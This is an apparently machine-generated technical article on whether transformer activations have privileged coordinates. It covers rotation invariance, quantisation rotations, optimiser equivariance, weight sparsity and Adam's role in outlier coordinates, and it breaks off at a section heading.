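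GPT-2 and many other models use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of the coordinates. This is the same as multiplying the vector by M = I − 11ᵀ/d, where 1 is the vector of all ones. Ashkboos and colleagues fold M into the embeddings and into every writing matrix, replacing each W_out with M W_out. The stream then always has mean zero, so the subtraction has no effect and LayerNorm reduces to RMSNorm with gains. LayerNorm's learned offset moves into the biases of the next layer. The stream loses only its component along the all-ones vector, which every LayerNorm would have discarded.

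If we keep LayerNorm instead, R must map the all-ones vector to itself or to its negative. LayerNorm therefore singles out one direction, but this direction is equally far from every coordinate axis, and the rotations that remain allowed still mix the coordinates. *KroQuant* (2026) reports a numerical check with a random rotation in 64 dimensions. Applying RMSNorm before or after the rotation gave the same result to within 1.7 × 10⁻⁶, while unmodified LayerNorm gave an error of order one.

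The argument does not extend to models that apply an extra normalisation to a block's output just before adding it to the stream, as Gemma 2 does. The update in these models is diag(γ)N(W_out z), where z is the vector inside the block and γ contains the normalisation's gains. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows that rotating W_out no longer rotates the update, because the gains sit between the matrix and the stream. There is no later matrix on that path to fold them into. Unless the gains are equal, this design treats the stream's native coordinates differently from a random rotation of them.

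### Rotating trained models

Computers round the numbers they store, so the algebra holds only approximately. Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had suggested that rounding might give the native coordinates a special role, because a model that adds large and small features would lose less precision by keeping them in separate coordinates. Elhage and colleagues tested this in their 2023 study of the residual stream. They trained a transformer with a version of RMSNorm that has one learned scale for all coordinates, and it performed as well as their standard LayerNorm model. They then applied one random rotation to every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream.

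The test loss before rotation was about 3.02 nats. Rotation raised it slightly on average, but by far less than the difference between two training runs with different random seeds. So this model's forward pass doesn't depend on the native coordinates, even with rounding. The model's large activations were still concentrated in a few of those coordinates, and the main suspected cause is the Adam optimizer.

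Sweeney tested larger models, but only with his narrower set of changes. Reordering and sign-flipping the coordinates of models such as Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B changed their logits by at most 0.00013. LayerNorm does not permit independent sign flips, and making them in GPT-2 produced a deviation of 105.8.

Engineers now routinely rotate language models to make them smaller or more efficient to run. SliceGPT rotates the residual stream onto its principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, and deletes those with the least variation. Deleting a quarter of the coordinates of LLaMA-2 70B raised its perplexity from 3.32 to 4.60. Ashkboos and colleagues had first tried deleting the rows or columns with the smallest norms, without rotation, and perplexity rose into the thousands after only a few deletions. The two methods differ in how they select what to delete as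 well as in their axes, but the comparison suggests that the original coordinates with small norms still matter to the model's performance.

SliceGPT uses a different rotation for each block, so it has to insert a matrix into each skip connection to convert between them. Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026), in *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, keep this scheme but choose directions partly by how strongly the model's output depends on them. With 30 per cent of the coordinates removed from Llama 3.2 3B, their method gave a perplexity of 30.1, compared with 57.2 for SliceGPT and 11.8 for the full model, so a direction with little variation can evidently still matter to the output.

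Quantisation, which stores numbers with fewer bits, benefits from rotation for a different reason. A quantiser rounds each number to a grid whose spacing depends on the largest value, so one very large coordinate makes the grid coarse for all the others. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) rotates the stream with a randomised Hadamard matrix, whose entries all have the same size and differ only in sign. Each new coordinate therefore mixes all the old ones with equal weight. With 4-bit weights and activations, LLaMA-2 70B's perplexity rose by at most 0.47.

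*SpinQuant* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) measured how such a rotation changes kurtosis. In LLaMA-2 7B, the values that blocks read from the stream had a kurtosis above 200 in many layers, and a random rotation lowered it to about 3 in all of them. The original and rotated models compute the same function at full precision.

Once the model is quantised, the choice of rotation does affect its behaviour. Liu and colleagues tried 100 random rotations of the same model at 4 bits, and the best had an average accuracy 13 percentage points higher than the worst. *GaugeQuant* (Bento and Seabra, 2026) attributes this effect to rounding, which acts on each coordinate separately and does not commute with rotation. A quantiser in the residual stream is an elementwise nonlinearity, so by the criterion that applies to MLP layers, a heavily quantised model does have privileged coordinates there.

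Later methods mostly differ in how they choose the rotation. *DartQuant* (2025) calibrates the rotation to the distribution of activations, and *ProcrustesGPT* (2025) searches for rotations that make the weight matrices easier to compress. *Activation Denoising* (2026) still uses QuaRot's random rotation by default.

### How to build a sentiment neuron

The same freedom lets us give a residual-stream coordinate almost any meaning. Suppose a linear probe finds a unit vector v such that v·x is high for positive text and low for negative text. We make v the first row of R and fill the other rows with unit vectors perpendicular to v and to one another. The first coordinate of Rx is then v·x. Once we adjust the other matrices to compensate for R, the model has a "sentiment neuron" at coordinate 1 and still produces the original logits.

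To see how much a rotation can change the scores, suppose the stream has 768 coordinates and sentiment s is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Let the stream be x = 3sv plus Gaussian noise with variance 1 in every direction, where v is a unit vector. After the rotation that maps v to the first coordinate axis, coordinate 1 equals 3s plus noise. Its sign matches the sentiment of 99.9 per cent of texts, and sentiment explains 9/(9 + 1) = 90 per cent of its variance.

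A different R can spread v evenly, so that each coordinate receives ±1/√768 = ±0.036 of it. Each coordinate is then ±0.108s plus noise. Its sign predicts sentiment correctly for only 54 per cent of texts, and sentiment explains 1.2 per cent of its variance. No sentiment neuron is left, but the model represents sentiment equally well in both versions, since a probe along the rotated direction Rv is still right for 99.9 per cent of texts.

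We could do this for up to 768 features at once, one per coordinate, if their directions are perpendicular. We can change scores computed across coordinates, such as the participation ratio, just as easily. For any single token, we can choose R so that its vector lies along one axis, which gives a participation ratio of 1, or so that all its coordinates are equal, which gives a ratio of 768.

Someone who sees only the outputs cannot tell these versions apart. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) develops tests for whether one model derives from another. It notes that rotating a copy can generally prevent its detection for this reason, although one of the paper's own tests still works.

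Scores for the native coordinates can still reflect how training produced the weights. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) accept this in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, but they argue that a researcher has to show that the score is stable across training runs before claiming anything beyond the one run.

At least the numbering of the coordinates changes between training runs. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) compared nine Pythia-70m language models trained from different random seeds. He used sparse autoencoders, which learn a dictionary of feature directions and reconstruct activations from them. An autoencoder trained on one model reconstructed another model's activations worse than a constant guess. After he fitted a single rotation between the two models, the autoencoder's explained variance came within 0.025 of what an autoencoder achieves on its own model.

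McCann concludes that the models differ by an essentially random rotation, because the fitted rotations are as far from the identity matrix as random ones and their eigenvalues have a similar spread. But randomly reordering the coordinates and randomly flipping their signs would give almost the same distance and spread, without changing kurtosis or participation ratios. The distance and spread therefore can't show whether different runs mix the coordinates or only reorder them and flip their signs.

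### Other free spaces inside a transformer

An MLP's output, W_out h, is a different vector from its hidden vector h. Rotating the stream replaces W_out with R W_out, so the output rotates while h stays the same. A study that scores "MLP neurons" therefore has to specify whether it measures h or W_out h. The output of an attention block also rotates with the stream.

Quantisation methods can fold a rotation of the residual stream into the stored weights, so it adds no computation when the model runs. QuaRot also rotates the MLP hidden vector, but no earlier weight matrix can absorb that rotation because it would have to pass through the nonlinearity. The model therefore has to compute it for every token. In Bento and Seabra's method, this step adds 3 to 5 per cent to the running time of an MLP block.

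The value vectors of an attention head can be transformed by any invertible matrix A, not only by a rotation as in the stream, because there is usually no normalisation between the value matrix and the output matrix. Each head can have its own A, unless several heads share one set of value vectors, in which case they must also share A. Each head averages over tokens with its own weights, so A cannot mix heads with different attention patterns, and the contribution of a whole head is still well defined.

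Bento and Seabra point out that weight decay narrows this freedom during training. Rotating a weight matrix leaves the penalty unchanged, but other invertible maps generally change it.

We can multiply all queries by an invertible matrix A and all keys by the inverse of Aᵀ without changing the attention score q·k. Rotary position embeddings remove most of this freedom. They group the coordinates into pairs and rotate each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different rate for each pair. To leave the scores unchanged, A must now commute with these rotations for every distance between tokens.

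In a plane, the only maps that commute with all rotations are rotations, possibly combined with a change of scale. Yao and colleagues show that we can therefore still rotate each pair by any fixed angle, the same for queries and keys, and multiply the query pair by a positive number s while dividing the key pair by s. We can no longer mix different pairs, and *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) finds that no other freedom remains. For a head with 128 coordinates, we can choose only 64 angles and 64 scales, instead of the 16,384 entries of A.

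Rotary embeddings fix the pairs of coordinates but not the two axes within a pair. A single coordinate of a query therefore has no well-defined specialisation score, but a pair can have one. For example, we can compute the kurtosis of a pair's length across inputs, because rotating the pair doesn't change its length and rescaling it doesn't change the kurtosis.

The scales can change a model's behaviour if another method depends on them. Yao and colleagues discuss KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosine similarity. Rescaling the pairs leaves every attention score unchanged but alters the cosines, so two models that compute the same function can discard different tokens.

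The table lists the freedom at each site. "Neuron scores" are the kurtosis of a neuron, variance explained and the Fourier score of a neuron's weights. "Vector scores" are the participation ratio and uncentred kurtosis of a vector.

| Site | Changes that preserve the function | Well-defined scores |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, with normalisation only before each block | One rotation shared by all layers | None for single coordinates |
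| Residual stream, with unequal gains on block outputs | Reordering and sign flips | Neuron scores, vector scores |
| MLP output and attention output | The same rotation as the stream | None for single coordinates |
| MLP hidden layer, ReLU | Reordering and positive scaling of each neuron | Neuron scores, class selectivity |
| MLP hidden layer, GELU without a gate | Reordering | Neuron scores, vector scores; class selectivity if mean activations are positive |
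| MLP hidden layer, SwiGLU | Reordering and non-zero scaling of each neuron | Neuron scores |
| Value vectors of a head | Any invertible map | None for single coordinates |
| Queries and keys, no rotary embeddings | Any invertible map, compensated in the other vector | None for single coordinates; the attention score q·k |
| Queries and keys, rotary embeddings | Turning and scaling within each pair | None for single coordinates; kurtosis of a pair's length, and a pair's contribution to the attention score |

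## How can training prefer coordinates that the loss does not see?

A transformer and a copy of it with a rotated residual stream make the same predictions, so they have the same training loss. The loss therefore does not favour the native coordinates over any others. But training also depends on the optimiser, which converts the loss gradient into weight updates, on any penalty or constraint that may act on the weights directly, and on the random distribution of the initial weights. If any of these treats the native axes differently from a random rotation of them, the trained network can have special coordinates that its architecture does not require.

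### The same gradient in two sets of axes

Gradient descent subtracts a multiple of the gradient g from the weights w:

w ← w − ηg,

where η is the learning rate. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient and one of its squared gradient:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)(g ⊙ g)

w ← w − η m̂ / (√v̂ + ε).

Here β₁ and β₂ control how slowly the averages change, and ε is a tiny constant such as 10⁻⁸. The hats mark a correction for starting both averages at zero. After t steps, m̂ = m/(1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ = v/(1 − β₂ᵗ). The square, the root and the division act on each coordinate separately.

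At the first step, m̂ = g and v̂ = g ⊙ g, so Adam subtracts η g/(|g| + ε) from each weight. Every weight therefore changes by almost exactly η, and only the sign of the change depends on the gradient.

Suppose a model has two weights and the gradient is (3, 4). If we describe the same weights along axes turned by 45 degrees, (x, y) becomes ((x − y)/√2, (x + y)/√2), and the gradient becomes (−0.71, 4.95). The table gives each optimiser's first step without the common factor −η.

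| | Gradient descent | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Step in the native axes | (3, 4) | (1, 1) |
| Step in the turned axes | (−0.71, 4.95) | (−1, 1) |
| The second step, turned back | (3, 4) | (0, 1.41) |

Gradient descent takes the same step in both cases. Adam's step differs from the gradient's direction by 8 degrees in the first case and 37 degrees in the second.

Adam's squaring causes the difference. Squaring the coordinates of (3, 4) and then rotating by 45° gives (−4.95, 17.68), while rotating first and then squaring gives (0.5, 24.5). The matrix ggᵀ, which rotates along with the gradient, contains the squares and products of the gradient's coordinates, here 9 and 16 on the diagonal and 12 in both entries off it. Adam keeps only the diagonal, but the diagonal in the rotated axes also depends on the 12s that Adam discards.

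A large ε weakens the effect, because g/(|g| + ε) then approaches g/ε, which is a gradient-descent step. With ε = 100, the first step for (3, 4) points less than one degree away from the gradient.

The same reasoning applies to the residual stream. If we replace a writing matrix W_out with R W_out, its gradient G becomes RG. A gradient descent step then gives R W_out − ηRG = R(W_out − ηG), which is the updated original matrix, rotated by R. As *An Isometric Stochastic Optimizer* (2023) points out, two transformers related by such a rotation therefore produce the same outputs at every step of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) if they see the same data in the same order. Their outputs generally differ when they are trained with Adam.

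Suppose the initial weights are independent Gaussian numbers with the same variance throughout each matrix. A rotated set of initial weights is then as likely as the original set. Under gradient descent, rotating the initial weights rotates the final model in the same way, so all rotated versions of a trained model are equally likely. Over many training runs, specialisation scores for the native coordinates of the residual stream must therefore have the same distribution as scores for randomly rotated ones.

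The argument fails if the normalisation layers have a separate learned gain for each coordinate. Plain gradient descent then updates one number per coordinate, which could give the model special coordinates. Folding the gains into the next matrix after training does not remove their influence on how the weights developed.

### Which optimisers respect rotation?

Singh developed an exact test for models in which two matrices U and V affect the loss only through their product UVᵀ. The query and key matrices of an attention head have this form when there are no rotary embeddings. Multiplying both matrices by a rotation Q leaves the product unchanged, because (UQ)(VQ)ᵀ = UQQᵀVᵀ = UVᵀ. An optimiser is rotation-equivariant if rotating the initial weights rotates its whole training path in the same way.

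Let G be the gradient for one of the two matrices. Rotating the weights changes G to GQ, so an equivariant update rule Φ has to satisfy Φ(GQ) = Φ(G)Q. Singh proves that a rule without memory, which uses only the current gradient, does so for every Q exactly when it has the form

Φ(G) = H(GGᵀ)G,

where H can be any function that converts the matrix GGᵀ into another matrix of the same size.

If Φ(G) = H(GGᵀ)G, then Φ is equivariant under rotation, because (GQ)(GQ)ᵀ = GGᵀ and so Φ(GQ) = H(GGᵀ)GQ = Φ(G)Q. For the converse, Singh first shows that every row of an equivariant update must be a linear combination of the rows of G, because any part outside their span would change under a reflection that leaves G unchanged. The coefficients can depend only on GGᵀ, because any two gradients with the same GGᵀ are rotations of each other.

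If the gradient G is the single row (3, 4), then GGᵀ = 25. An equivariant rule can only scale this gradient by a factor that depends on 25. Adam's first step, (1, 1), is not a multiple of (3, 4), so Adam is not equivariant.

A rule that applies a fixed nonlinear function φ to every coordinate cannot be rotation-equivariant. Rotation leaves the zero vector unchanged, so φ(0) must be 0. Rotating (x, 0) by an angle θ gives (x cos θ, x sin θ), so equivariance requires φ(x cos θ) = φ(x) cos θ. Since cos θ takes every value between −1 and 1, the graph of φ must be a straight line through the origin.

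Most optimisers also use past gradients, so Singh checked each of the common ones separately. He then compared how nine of them reconstruct a hidden 40 × 40 matrix of rank three from 462 random linear measurements. Infinitely many matrices fit the measurements, and the optimiser determines which one training finds. The recovery error is the distance between that matrix and the hidden one, divided by the hidden matrix's size.

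| Optimiser | How it scales the update | Equivariant? | Recovery error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | Sets every non-zero singular value of the averaged gradient to 1 | Yes | 0.000 |
| Gradient descent | One learning rate for all weights | Yes | 0.131 |
| Single-scale Adam | One average of squared gradients, shared by all weights | Yes | 0.201 |
| Shampoo | Matrix roots of accumulated GGᵀ and GᵀG | Yes | 0.286 |
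| Lion | Sign of each coordinate of an averaged gradient | No | 0.425 |
| Signum | Sign of each coordinate of an averaged gradient | No | 0.445 |
| RMSProp | Separate average of squared gradients for each weight | No | 0.527 |
| Adafactor | Squared gradients estimated from row and column sums | No | 0.543 |
| Adam | Separate averages of gradients and squared gradients for each weight | No | 0.573 |

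The errors are averages over three random seeds, with the learning rate that worked best for each optimiser. Every run of an equivariant optimiser did at least as well as every run of a coordinate-wise one.

The second column from the right follows from algebra, but the neat ordering of the errors does not. With a longer training schedule, signum recovered the matrix almost exactly, while another equivariant rule that Singh constructed had an error of 0.61, worse than Adam's. He also ran a version of Adam that shares one average of squared gradients within each row of U and V, which restores equivariance but still gives different rows different step sizes. This closed about 30 per cent of the gap between Adam and single-scale Adam, so most of Adam's disadvantage on this task comes from its unequal step sizes, even when they respect rotation.

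Muon's place in the table needs a qualification for transformers. As is standard, Singh's transformer experiments used Muon to train the weight matrices and Adam to train the embeddings and the output layer. This combination is still equivariant for rotations inside an attention head, but not for rotations of the residual stream, because the embeddings write to the stream and the output layer reads from it.

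### Identical copies that drift apart

Singh next tested whether the algebra matters in a trained transformer. The model had two layers with four attention heads each, and it learned addition modulo 47. He made a copy in which he multiplied each head's query and key matrices by the same random rotation. The two models computed the same function, and he trained them with the same optimiser on the same data in the same order.

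After a single Adam step, the logits of the rotated copies differed by about 0.4 per cent. Rounding errors alone could make two runs diverge, so Singh also trained a copy with random changes of about 10⁻⁷ to its weights and no rotation. These changes caused a difference four orders of magnitude smaller than the one between rotated copies.

By the end of training, the products W_QᵀW_K of the two copies differed by 56 per cent, averaged over heads. The rotation cancels in this product, so the copies had learned different attention functions. With SGD and single-scale Adam, the copies stayed equivalent up to rounding error. Muon's copies separated, but no further than slightly perturbed copies trained with Muon, which suggests that numerical instability caused the separation.

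These small networks got only about 40 per cent of held-out sums right, but the first-step split also appeared in larger models and in a six-layer model trained on text. The two copies of the text model had almost equal final validation losses, 1.579 and 1.585. Adam's bias towards certain axes can therefore change what a network learns without noticeably changing its performance.

The two text models remained much more alike than models from two independent runs. Singh averaged their weights after rotating each head of one model to match the other as closely as possible. The averaged model's loss was 0.052 nats higher than the mean loss of the two originals, compared with an increase of 1.72 nats for models from different random starting weights.

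Lowering the learning rate does not remove Adam's dependence on axes. Singh used Adam and gradient descent to fill in missing entries in satellite and aerial images. He lowered Adam's learning rate by more than three orders of magnitude and compared the fitted matrices at equal training loss. The distance between Adam's solution and gradient descent's stopped shrinking while it was still hundreds of times the distance between two gradient-descent runs with different learning rates.

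### Adam singles out a set of axes, but no single axis

Some rotations make no difference to Adam. A quarter turn changes the gradient (3, 4) to (−4, 3). Adam's step is then (−1, 1), and turning it back gives (1, 1), the same as without the rotation. The same is true of every signed permutation, a matrix that only reorders coordinates and flips their signs, because squaring the gradient's coordinates removes their signs and commutes with reordering.

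Singh checked this on the matrix-recovery task. A signed permutation moved the initial weights about as far as a random rotation did (1.41 and 1.42 times their length, respectively). The random rotation changed the matrix that Adam found by 33 per cent, while the signed permutation changed it by less than one part in a trillion.

Adam therefore distinguishes the native axes from other directions, but not from one another. If a coordinate of the residual stream becomes unusual during training, which one it is depends on chance in the starting weights or the data, and a different coordinate can have the same role in another run.

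Randomly rotating the starting weights also made no clear difference to Adam's average error, which changed by −0.008 ± 0.017 across twelve versions of the recovery task. Gaussian starting weights are equally likely in every orientation, so no rotation of this kind can systematically help or hurt Adam.

Adam can perform worse when a rotation mixes weights with different roles. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, Zhang, Maes and colleagues (2025) rotate the axes in which Adam works without changing the network. They compute the gradient, rotate it, use Adam to calculate an update, and rotate the update back. In a 2024 version of the paper, a random rotation of the whole parameter space slowed the training of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 by 16 per cent and that of a small image transformer by 96 per cent. It barely affected ResNet-50, an image classifier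 without attention.

After the global rotation, Adam's averages of squared gradients were more alike across weights, so it gave the weights more similar step sizes and lost some of its ability to adapt to each one. But rotating each layer onto the singular vectors of its gradient matrix instead made training faster than in the native axes.

These results are weaker evidence about the residual stream than they might seem, because a global rotation mixes weights from different layers, whereas rotating the stream mixes only the coordinates of one vector. Zhang and colleagues also ran a closer test, in which they rotated only the weights leading into each neuron. In a matrix that takes the stream as input, those weights correspond to the stream's coordinates, so Adam no longer worked in the stream's native coordinates. GPT-2 trained slightly faster than it did without the rotation.

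Rotating the weights that lead out of each neuron slowed training. In a matrix that writes to the stream, these weights also correspond to stream coordinates. But in a matrix that reads from the stream, the same rotation mixes weights from different neurons, so the slowdown cannot be attributed to the stream.

### Special axes with nothing on them

An optimiser can depend strongly on a set of axes without aligning anything with them. In the two-weight example, Adam's first step in the native axes was (1, 1), a direction as far from both axes as possible. With n weights, the first step has n coordinates of nearly equal size, so its participation ratio is about n, the maximum.

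DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025), in *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, give an example in which this diagonal direction persists to the end of training. They trained a small ReLU network to separate two classes of points in the plane. One class forms a single cluster on the left, and the other two clusters on the right, one above the other. The best boundary between the classes is bent. Vasudeva and colleagues had shown that Adam learns a bent boundary close to this one, while gradient descent learns a straight line.

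DePavia and colleagues then rotated the data by π/32, or less than six degrees. Rotating a network's inputs is equivalent to rotating its first-layer weights, so gradient descent learned the same boundary as before, rotated with the data. Adam now also learned a straight line, but it was a worse boundary than gradient descent's.

To explain this, they analysed a simplified Adam without running averages, which moves each weight by η in the direction that lowers the loss. They proved that, for a range of data distributions and rotation angles, the two coordinates of a hidden neuron's gradient always have the same sign. Every step therefore adds η(1, 1) to the neuron's input weights or subtracts it from them, depending on the neuron's fixed output weight. The input weights approach the direction (1, 1)/√2 or its opposite for every rotation angle in that range.

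The data rotated by π/32 do not satisfy the conditions of the proof, but both the simplified rule and Adam itself still learned the predicted boundary. It also appeared when the network had biases and trainable output weights. This is a toy problem with a two-dimensional input, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about transformers. But it shows that an optimiser with a preferred basis need not produce neurons that each respond to one coordinate. The final weights are tied to the native axes but spread as evenly as possible over both coordinates.

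DePavia and colleagues also removed the dependence on the data's orientation. Before training, they sampled gradients g at random weight settings, averaged the matrices ggᵀ, and ran Adam using the eigenvectors of the average as coordinates. These eigenvectors rotate with the data, and so did the boundary Adam learned. With a larger ε than usual, the boundary was bent again at every angle they plotted.

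Because Adam is not equivariant, a transformer's residual stream can have special coordinates, but this does not establish whether large activations or interpretable features will lie along them. Finding out requires measuring trained models, for example by comparing the stream's kurtosis under different optimisers.

### Penalties and sparse weights

The usual form of weight decay, the L2 penalty, does not favour one rotation over another, because rotating the axes leaves the sum of squared weights unchanged. For the weights (3, 4), that sum is 25 before and after the rotation. As Singh notes, adding weight decay therefore does not change which optimisers are equivariant.

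An L1 penalty adds up the absolute values instead. It is 7 for (3, 4) and 5.66 for the same weights in the turned axes. If we turn the axes until the vector becomes (5, 0), the penalty falls to 5, the lowest possible value for a vector of this length. An L1 penalty on the matrices that read from and write to the residual stream therefore favours rotations of the stream that leave few large entries in those matrices. Unlike Adam's coordinate-wise scaling, it explicitly rewards aligning weights with the axes, even if the optimiser is plain gradient descent.

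A limit on the number of non-zero weights is a stricter form of the same pressure. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models on Python code under such a limit in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They used AdamW, a version of Adam with separate weight decay, and after every step set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. They tightened the limit gradually, and the sparsest models ended up with only about one non-zero weight in a thousand.

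Each neuron in such a model can read from or write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream. A concept spread over hundreds of coordinates would need more connections than the neuron has, so training favours storing the concept in one or a few coordinates. Rotating the stream would preserve the function the model computes but make nearly all the weights non-zero, which the limit on non-zero weights rules out.

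Single coordinates came to match recognisable concepts. One task was to predict whether a Python string closes with a single or double quotation mark. Gao and colleagues reduced the model to a circuit of 12 nodes and nine connections that does this almost perfectly. The first MLP layer writes to two coordinates of the stream. One is positive at an opening quotation mark of either kind, and the other is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one. A later attention head uses the first coordinate to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string.

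In another circuit, one coordinate encodes how deeply a list is nested. An attention head computes it by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. This suggested that the signal would become too weak in a very long list, and the complete model did start to close long nested lists with too few brackets. This successful prediction is better evidence for the coordinate's role than a set of inputs that activate it.

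Gao and colleagues picked these circuits for their apparent simplicity, but the broader measurements support the same conclusion. Averaged over 20 tasks, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar training loss. The kurtosis of the residual stream also rose as the weights became sparser. Gao and colleagues used AdamW at every level of sparsity, so the choice of optimiser cannot explain this trend. The models also had a second coordinate-wise constraint, which allowed only a quarter of the activations at each node location to be non-zero. This constraint applied to what blocks read from and wrote to the residual stream, not to the stream itself, but it may have contributed to the alignment.

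The alignment was still incomplete. Gao and colleagues found that some nodes had more than one meaning outside the chosen tasks, and that more complex concepts remained spread over several nodes. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, so ordinary language models are not trained under this constraint.

Another experiment suggests that a dense model can represent the same kind of concept without a coordinate for it. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with maps that translate between its activations and those of an existing dense model. They then changed the sparse model's coordinate for the type of quotation mark and used a linear map to translate the change into the dense model. This made the dense model much more likely to produce a single quotation mark. A linear map can send one coordinate to any direction, so this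 works whether or not the dense model has a matching coordinate.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extended the analysis to single weights. A weight connects one coordinate to another, so a simple explanation of what it does usually requires both coordinates to have a clear meaning. A substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse transformers passed tests for such an explanation. The dense comparison models, including Pythia-70m, did not show this.

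## Does Adam cause the outlier coordinates of trained transformers?

Most trained transformers have outlier coordinates, a few coordinates of the residual stream whose values are many times larger than the rest on most inputs. Tim Dettmers drew attention to them in 2022, and Elhage and colleagues cite values up to 20 times larger than in any other coordinate. The architecture gives little reason to expect this, since a large activation could equally point in a direction that spreads it over every coordinate. Experiments with other optimisers and rotated axes indicate that Adam is the main reason the large values sit on single coordinates. Learned normalisation gains can also have this effect, and the size of the values also depends on attention, normalisation and weight decay.

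### What kurtosis across coordinates can detect

Suppose a feature adds a vector of length 100 to a stream with 1,280 coordinates. If the vector points in a random direction, it typically changes each coordinate by about 100/√1,280 = 2.8, and many such features together still give a kurtosis near 3. If the vector lies along one axis, it changes that coordinate by the full 100 and the kurtosis rises steeply. Kurtosis therefore detects outlier coordinates without a threshold for what counts as large.

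A kurtosis of 3 doesn't prove that the basis is unprivileged. If 1,280 features each had their own coordinate, and their strengths were independent Gaussians with the same variance, the kurtosis would be 3 even though every coordinate had exactly one meaning. A random rotation wouldn't change the distribution of these activation vectors, so the alignment couldn't be detected from activation statistics alone, without knowing what the features are.

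Averaging kurtosis over tokens can also hide a privileged basis. A vector whose coordinates all have the same size, differing only in sign, has a kurtosis of 1. If half the tokens have such vectors and the other half have vectors with a kurtosis of 5, the average is 3.

### Ruling out normalisation and rounding

Elhage and colleagues looked for the cause in a transformer with 200 million parameters and a stream of 1,280 coordinates. They counted a value as an outlier if it was above 6 or below −6. Over a test batch of about 131,000 tokens, 20 to 60 coordinates in a typical layer had at least one outlier, and the number grew in later layers.

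LayerNorm's separate gain for each coordinate did not cause the outliers, because a model with one learned scale instead also had them, with slightly heavier tails if anything. Rotating that model after training barely changed its loss, but rounding could still have mattered during training.

They therefore trained two models with fixed random rotations. In the shared-rotation model, every block multiplies its output by the same rotation R before adding it to the stream, and undoes R when it reads from the stream. The weights and the computation inside the blocks therefore use a different set of axes from the stream. In the independent-rotations model, every read and every write has its own rotation. Neither change restricts the functions the network can compute, and both models ended with essentially the same loss as the original.

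The kurtosis of the residual stream was almost exactly 3 in both the shared-rotation and independent-rotations models. But after undoing R, just before the MLP, the shared-rotation model's vectors had tails about as heavy as the original model's. The independent-rotations model had only small tails there, mostly in early layers.

This is strong evidence that rounding doesn't cause the outliers. A computer loses precision when it adds large and small numbers, and blocks add their outputs in the stream's axes. The shared-rotation model had no outliers in those axes, and its loss was no worse. Its outliers appeared in the axes in which the model stores its weights and Adam rescales gradients. With independent rotations, these axes differ from one matrix to the next, so a direction that lies on one axis for one block is spread across several axes for another. The tails that remained were small,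 which suggests that an outlier needs many layers contributing to the same coordinate.

Elhage and colleagues only tentatively attributed the outlier coordinates to Adam. It was the strongest coordinate-dependent operation left after they ruled out the others, but they had not yet trained a model without it.

### Training without Adam

The most direct test is to train the same model with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which has no preferred axes. In a 12-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories, excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 using SGD with momentum. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, but because it did reach it, the absence of outliers can't be explained by the SGD model having learned less.

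In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) ran a larger set of comparisons on GPT-2-style models with 130 million parameters. They also built OrthoAdam, which uses fixed random orthogonal matrices to run Adam along rotated axes without changing the network. Zhang, Maes and colleagues used a similar method.

Most of their models also use a modified softmax. Ordinary softmax makes a head's attention weights add up to 1, so a head with nothing relevant to attend to must still put weight somewhere, usually on the first token. The modified version adds 1 to the denominator, so the weights can all be small. The table gives the results, with kurtosis averaged over layers. "Gains" means a separate normalisation gain for each coordinate.

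| Optimiser | Normalisation | Softmax | Perplexity | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | RMSNorm, gains | Modified | 26.6 | 230.4 |
| Adam | RMSNorm, one scale | Modified | 26.6 | 140.0 |
| RMSProp | RMSNorm, one scale | Modified | 27.4 | 70.5 |
| SGD with momentum | RMSNorm, one scale | Modified | 25.3 | 5.0 |
| SGD without momentum | RMSNorm, one scale | Modified | 33.4 | 3.2 |
| OrthoAdam | RMSNorm, one scale | Modified | 26.8 | 3.0 |
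| OrthoAdam | RMSNorm, one scale | Ordinary | 27.3 | 323.0 |
| OrthoAdam | RMSNorm, gains | Modified | 26.7 | 380.9 |
| OrthoAdam | LayerNorm, gains | Modified | 26.6 | 188.4 |

The SGD models trained eight times longer than the others, and SGD with momentum reached a better perplexity than Adam and had almost no outliers. Both results are evidence against undertraining as the explanation for SGD's lack of outliers. Kaul and colleagues attribute outliers to Adam's running averages of both the gradient and its square. The average of the gradient is probably not a cause, though, because averaging commutes with rotation and SGD with momentum uses it too.

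OrthoAdam also worked in larger models. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, ordinary training gave an average kurtosis of 1,657 at the first token and 352 at later tokens. OrthoAdam and the modified softmax together lowered these to 3.1 and 3.0 without worsening perplexity. The often-quoted fall from 1,657 to 3.1 therefore reflects both changes and applies only to the first token.

In 130-million-parameter models with a longer training schedule, the two changes affected different tokens:

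| Training | First token | Later tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, ordinary softmax | 514.9 | 141.5 |
| Adam, modified softmax | 175.4 | 144.2 |
| OrthoAdam, ordinary softmax | 446.4 | 20.2 |
| OrthoAdam, modified softmax | 10.1 | 7.3 |

The optimiser accounts for most of the kurtosis at later tokens, but hardly changes the first token unless the softmax changes too.

That first-token result is hard to explain. Softmax doesn't act on the coordinates of the stream, so it shouldn't favour any of them. If OrthoAdam's random matrices mix all of the stream's coordinates and the normalisation has only one scale, every rotation of the trained model should be equally likely, and the average kurtosis should be about 3. A value in the hundreds means these runs had another source of axis dependence.

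### Adam along better axes

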